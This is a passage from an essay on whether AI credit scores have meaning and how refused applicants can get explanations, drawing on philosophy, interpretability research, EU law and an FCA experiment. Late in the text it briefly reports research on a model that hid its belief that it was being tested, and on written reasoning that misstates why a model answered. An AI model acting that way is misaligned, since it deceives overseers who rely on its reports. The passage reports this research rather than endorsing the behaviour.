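S is just as awkward for people who think that 550 has content. If the network tracks S, they have to explain why the output means *high risk* and not *S*. They could appeal to Pat's intentions or the bank's interests, but finding the right meaning would not make the score more reliable, since a meaningful score can be false. If a solvent applicant gets 550 because her file was perturbed, the bank loses a good customer whether or not the score has content. An advantage of the content view is that she can say the score was wrong.

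Cappelen and Dever conjecture that the two views will eventually merge, which could happen from either direction. Someone who holds the evidence view will want to say that SmartCredit malfunctioned when it gave the solvent applicant 550, and this requires an account of what the score is supposed to indicate. Such an account is close to the teleosemantic idea that what a signal means depends on what it is for. Similarly, anyone who chooses between possible meanings by how much the bank could learn has to check what the scores are good evidence for.

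The sceptic need not yet accept that the theory of content amounts to the same thing as her own. Mścisławski complains that the 2021 book turns to a new philosophical tool whenever the last one gives unsatisfactory results, without properly justifying the change or saying whether the failure is permanent. The sceptic could fairly ask to see a finished theory first.

### A "yes" that nobody can translate

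Someone can be sure that an output means something without being able to say what. Cappelen and Dever describe a lending program that goes through several rounds of training. It is first trained on whether borrowers default, so its "yes" plausibly means that an applicant is likely to repay. It is next trained on costly defaults, and later on the bank's overall health. The program still answers "yes" or "no", but by the end nobody can say what its "yes" means.

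Even changing the aim from avoiding defaults to avoiding costly defaults can reverse a decision. Suppose Ann wants to borrow £5,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of defaulting, while Ben wants £300,000 and has a 5 per cent chance. If the bank recovers nothing after a default, its expected loss is £1,000 on Ann's loan and £15,000 on Ben's. The program will rank Ben higher if the aim is to avoid defaults, but Ann higher if the aim is to avoid costly ones. If the aim is the health of the bank, the answer may have little to do with the applicant. The program might refuse a perfectly reliable borrower because the bank already has too many loans in her town.

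The example doesn't quite prove that the meaning can't be known. An obvious candidate is that lending to this applicant would be good for the bank, and the bank could test whether the program's answers fit that meaning. But the example shows that an output can keep its wording while its meaning changes. If the bank kept telling everyone it refused that they were high risk, it would be telling the reliable borrower something false, even though the program had done what the bank trained it to do.

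In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever think that if an AI can use human words for contents of its own, humans may be unable to express some of those contents. They imagine a system that searches medical records, weather patterns, crime reports and other data for the cause of falling lifespans in a community. It indicates a crucial factor by pointing to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor might be a disease that nobody has named yet, or it might not fit any human category. They say credit scorers need familiar contents, though the retrained program shows that such a system can lack them.

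If nobody can translate an output, a sceptic will ask why anyone should think it has a meaning. Some followers of the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson would say that an interpreter can always find a translation by working out what a speaker believes and wants. Cappelen and Dever reply that interpreters might recognize that aliens were sorting objects intelligently, yet find no human category that matched the sorting. They add that the method may not apply to an AI at all, since an AI might have no beliefs or desires.

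This shows that alien content is possible, but gives little reason to expect any in SmartCredit. On the teleosemantic proposal, SmartCredit's output is a claim only because of its function, and its most obvious function is to rate risk for the bank. So the best reason to think that 550 means anything also suggests that it means something the bank can put into words.

If a scorer turned out to have alien content, Cappelen and Dever see two ways to deal with it. The first, bridging, is to find a human content that corresponds closely enough to the alien one. Someone who hears "ouch" can treat it as the report "I am in pain", although on some theories the cry expresses pain without reporting it. The second, integration, is to adopt the alien content, for example by coining a word for whatever the system groups together. The bank could call Lucie "smartrisky" and repeat SmartCredit's verdict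 without mistranslating it. But the bank would learn nothing about her chances of repaying until it checked how often smartrisky people default, and it would then be using the score purely as evidence.

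## Would meaning give Lucie an explanation?

Even if the bank knew what Lucie's score of 550 meant, it might not be able to tell her why she got it. In Cappelen and Dever's story, she asks whether it was because of her low income, her late card payments in her early twenties, or her following several fans of French film on Twitter. The bank can find all three in her file, but it can't tell her how SmartCredit weighed them.

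Lucie wants to know what to change before she applies again, and whether the bank has treated her arbitrarily. The bank also has a reason to care, since SmartCredit's mistakes are harder to find if nobody knows what leads to its scores. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make AI systems' decisions understandable, work on questions like hers. Cappelen and Dever end their book by suggesting that many of these researchers are looking for explanations in the wrong place.

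### From content to reasons

Cappelen and Dever think Lucie is entitled to a justification, and not just to an assurance that the algorithm is reliable. Their argument goes like this:

1. A justification supports a claim, so there must be a claim to support, such as that Lucie is high risk.
2. Reasons have content too. "She paid late twice" can support the claim only because it is about her and can be true or false.
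3. Lucie has to know exactly what the output claims before she can ask for reasons for it.
4. Content depends on outside factors such as training, and nobody can find it by examining the network's computations.
5. People explain and justify what they do without knowing anything about the computational structure of their brains.

They conclude that explaining a decision does not require knowing the internal computations, and they find it "exceedingly tempting" to conclude that such knowledge is also irrelevant. If it is irrelevant, researchers who study a network's internals will never find reasons there.

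They admit that this does not give Lucie a justification. At best they have shown how SmartCredit's output could be a claim about her, which they call a first step. They also leave open what kind of reason she needs. In one of their examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. Reducing childhood obesity may be a good reason for the tax, but the real reason may be that many legislators own shares in bottled-water companies. Similarly, Lucie's late payments might be a good reason to refuse her even if it was her interest in French film that lowered her score.

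European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions that affect them. In their 2024 paper, Cappelen and Dever point out that this is hard to provide even if a system has human contents, and harder if its contents are alien. If Lucie's score fell because she belonged to a category that no human language has a word for, she wouldn't understand an accurate report of the reason. They offer their methods for dealing with alien content as a start, and complain that the leading surveys of explainable AI draw on little or no contemporary philosophy.

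### Unnecessary but not irrelevant

Lucie could demand a justification even if SmartCredit's output is not a claim. The bank has refused her a loan, and people can owe reasons for what they do as well as for what they say. A landlord who changes the locks without saying anything still owes the tenant a reason. A sceptic who treats Lucie's score of 550 as mere evidence could therefore tell her that the bank refused her because low scorers often default. That would be a reason for the refusal, but it would not explain why her score was low.

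The claim that reasons must have content is also controversial, as Cappelen and Dever concede in a footnote. Some philosophers hold that the reasons that count in favour of an action are simply facts. On that view, Lucie's late payments could be a reason to refuse her whether or not anything in SmartCredit represents them.

People can drive without knowing how an engine works, but a mechanic needs to know when the car breaks down. The comparison with brains is weaker, because people get by without neuroscience largely by telling each other their reasons. Lucie can't question SmartCredit the way she could question a loan officer who told her he based his decision on the late payments.

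Studying a system's internals is still useful if externalism is true. Even if outside facts settle which number in Lucie's file stands for her income and which for her late payments, they don't settle which of the two lowered her score. A loan officer, similarly, may know both facts and care about only one. To find out which number lowered Lucie's score, somebody has to examine SmartCredit's calculation, or at least run it again with different inputs.

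### What would have changed the score

Running the network again with changed data needs no theory of meaning. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill et al., 2025) describes methods that search for what computer scientists call counterfactual explanations, which are small changes to an applicant's data that would have led to a different decision. One tool, DiCE, looks for several sets of changes to show the applicant more than one way to get a better score.

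Here is an example with invented figures. The bank lends to anyone who scores 600 or more. Lucie's file differs from a typical applicant's in only two ways, her two late payments and her heavy use of her credit card. The bank runs SmartCredit on four versions of the file:

| Late payments | Card use | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Typical | 650 |
| Two | Typical | 600 |
| None | Heavy | 620 |
| Two | Heavy | 550 |

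Lucie can't undo the late payments, but if she brings her card use down to the typical level, she will score 600 and get the loan. She can learn this without knowing what 550 means, and it would be just as true if 550 were only a sign of risk. She does need to know what the inputs mean, since it wouldn't help to hear that the 41,207th number in her file should be 0.4 instead of 0.9. But the bank can tell her what they mean, because it knows how it turned her application into numbers.

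She might also ask how much each factor contributed. A widely used method called SHAP calculates this by averaging a factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. If the bank starts from 650 and adds the late payments first, they take off 50 points. If it adds them after the card use, they take off 70, so their average effect is 60. Card use takes off 30 or 50 points, depending on the order, for an average of 40. Together the two factors account for the 100 points between 650 and 550. The late payments lowered her score more, but card use is the factor she can change.

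These contributions depend on whom the bank compares her with. If it used only applicants who also had two late payments, it would start from 600. The late payments would then contribute nothing, and card use would account for all of the remaining 50 points. Bauer and colleagues warn that a lender could choose a comparison group that hides the effect of an applicant's gender. It could also pick counterfactuals that put the responsibility on the applicant, such as earning more, and leave out any that would expose illegal discrimination.

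Even a true counterfactual may not justify the score. Suppose Lucie would have scored 610 if she had not followed the fans of French film. She could unfollow them and apply again, but she would also have good grounds to complain, because her taste in films seems to have nothing to do with repaying a mortgage. The same fact would be a good reason for a high score from a program that predicted who would buy cinema tickets. So Cappelen and Dever are right that Lucie needs to know what a score is about, or at least what it is for, to judge whether a reason is a good one, although she can find out what lowered her score without knowing this.

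### Looking for reasons inside the network

Changing the inputs shows which of them mattered, but not what happened between the inputs and the score. Lucie also wanted to know whether SmartCredit had arrived at 550 through other meaningful considerations, such as that she was short of money. An internalist would look for these considerations inside the network.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes doing this with programs that keep a running log of what an AI system takes to be true, with what probability, and what it is aiming at. A more ambitious version would also record which of these states led to which others. For Lucie, such a log might show that SmartCredit went from her late payments and heavy card use to her being short of money, and from there to a high risk of default. The proposal does not require SmartCredit to have a mind. Chalmers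 thinks that even a thermostat can, in an undemanding sense, represent the temperature and have a target.

Chalmers replies to the externalism behind Cappelen and Dever's argument, though he does not cite them. He suggests giving the interpreter facts about the system's surroundings as well as its internal states. Alternatively, the interpreter could look only for narrow content, the part of a state's content that depends on nothing outside the system. He also suggests a compromise, in which the interpreter uses outside facts where they are available and rough descriptions where they aren't, such as "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

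For SmartCredit, a description of this kind might be "whatever the trainers were marking", which would not help Lucie much. The bank has the training records, so it would do better to use facts from outside the network. Chalmers's reply therefore does not refute externalism, but it gives externalists a reason to look inside the network, which Cappelen and Dever were tempted to call a mistake.

He describes an experiment that combines the two kinds of evidence. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on the board game Othello, then trained small programs called probes to identify, from the network's internal activity, which squares held black pieces and which held white ones. When the researchers changed the activity for a black piece on a square to the activity for a white one, the network made moves that suited the changed board. So the activity both matches something outside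 the network and affects what the network does.

A bank could try the same thing with SmartCredit by training a probe to detect whether applicants are short of money, altering the activity the probe picks out, and seeing whether the scores change. But it would first need to know which borrowers in a large set were short of money, and that is much harder to find out than the position of pieces on a board. The probe would also find only what the bank had thought to look for. Chalmers says researchers have no broad and reliable technique for logging an AI's reasons.

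Internalists have had better evidence since then. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a pair of language models to put another model's internal states into words. The first turns a list of internal numbers into a description, the second tries to recover the numbers from the description alone, and training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. When the researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with independent methods. Nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone. If studying a system's internals can reveal beliefs of this kind, it is hard to see how it could be irrelevant to explaining the system's behaviour.

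SmartCredit is a poor candidate for the same method because both members of the pair start as copies of the model under study, so that model has to be able to write. The training also does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so independent checks matter.

Other tools are improving too. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a better method for reading out the concepts that a language model represents partway through its calculation. But two leading laboratories no longer mainly aim for a complete account of how a large network works. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains that Google DeepMind's team has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to improve safety within 18 months. The bank may therefore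 not get a full translation of SmartCredit's calculations for a long time.

The bank might instead replace SmartCredit with a chatbot that writes out its reasoning before giving a score. Lucie could then examine its stated reasons, as she could with a loan officer, but they might not be the real ones. Chalmers cites work by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) suggesting that language models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer. The problem may be getting worse, since Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The bank would have to vary the chatbot's inputs or look inside it to check its stated reasons, so studying internals would be more useful with a system that states its reasons.

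### What the law gives a refused applicant

European courts have already ruled on what someone in Lucie's position can demand. Bauer and colleagues describe an Austrian case in which a phone company refused a woman a contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-scoring firm, had given her a poor score. She later obtained a very good score, but nobody would clearly explain to her how the firm had arrived at the first one. The firm argued that its method was a trade secret.

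In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that she was entitled to the relevant information about the procedure and principles the firm had applied in using her data, in a form she could understand. Trade secrecy did not give the firm an absolute right to refuse. Bauer and colleagues think the Court had counterfactual explanations in mind, which would show an applicant what she could change to get a different result.

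A regional court in Bayreuth, Germany, was more specific. It ordered a credit bureau to disclose how much weight each item of data had carried, and what the score would have been without it. In the invented example, if "without" means replacing an item with its typical value, Lucie would learn that she would have scored 620 without the late payments and 600 without the heavy card use. Those gains of 70 and 50 points add up to 120, but removing both factors would gain her only 100. Each factor makes the other worse, so the two gains include the same 20 points. An applicant who took the two figures as shares of the total would be misled.

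Other European legislation gives applicants related rights. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires member states to let consumers obtain from a lender a clear explanation of an automated assessment of their creditworthiness, including its logic and risks. Article 86 of the AI Act provides for an explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Neither provision requires a lender to show what gives a score its meaning. The directive presupposes that the system assesses creditworthiness, which is what Lucie asked the bank to explain.

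### Which explanations help people spot mistakes

An applicant can have a right to an explanation and still get one that doesn't help her. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, tested this for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator. They asked 8,860 UK adults to each imagine being five different applicants for credit. An algorithm had helped to decide each application, and the participants had to accept or challenge the result. Two of the decisions were correct, and the other three were wrongful rejections, each caused by a different kind of error.

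The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four kinds of explanation. The first listed all the data available to the algorithm, with averages for past applicants, but did not show which items it had used. The second listed only the items it had used, with their importance and effect. The third combined elements of both, and the fourth added the exact rule behind the decision. The table gives the percentage of participants who judged correctly, along with the percentage who felt confident about challenging a decision:

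| | All data | Items used | Combined | Combined with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82 | 79 | 78 | 75 |
| Error in the data | 92 | 94 | 94 | 92 |
| Too much weight on one item | 77 | 71 | 71 | 59 |
| Relevant items ignored | 51 | 40 | 36 | 31 |
| Felt confident | 72 | 78 | 76 | 76 |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but did worse overall. About 94 per cent of participants in every group accepted the correct rejection, so the list of all the data did not simply make people suspicious. Belton and colleagues suggest that extra information may have made errors harder to spot, or led people to check whether the algorithm had followed its rule instead of whether the rule was good. The list itself may also have helped, because it put favourable facts that the algorithm had ignored, such as a high income, next to the average for past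 applicants.

The results may not carry over to SmartCredit. The algorithm was a small decision tree, an easy-to-follow series of yes-or-no tests, and the participants had no loan of their own at stake. Every group also received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether any of the four explanations was better than none.

It does show that people can know exactly how an algorithm reached a decision and still miss that the decision was wrong. The FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) reproduces the messages that participants saw. For the correct rejection, the rule was to reject anyone with more than 0.5 debt collection accounts opened against them in the last 24 months, which means one or more. In one of the wrongful rejections, the algorithm used only debt collection accounts, so it rejected an applicant who earned £180,000 and was using only 11 per cent of the available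 credit. Participants who checked the rule would have found that the algorithm had followed it. To see the mistake, they had to ask whether someone with those finances was likely to miss a payment.
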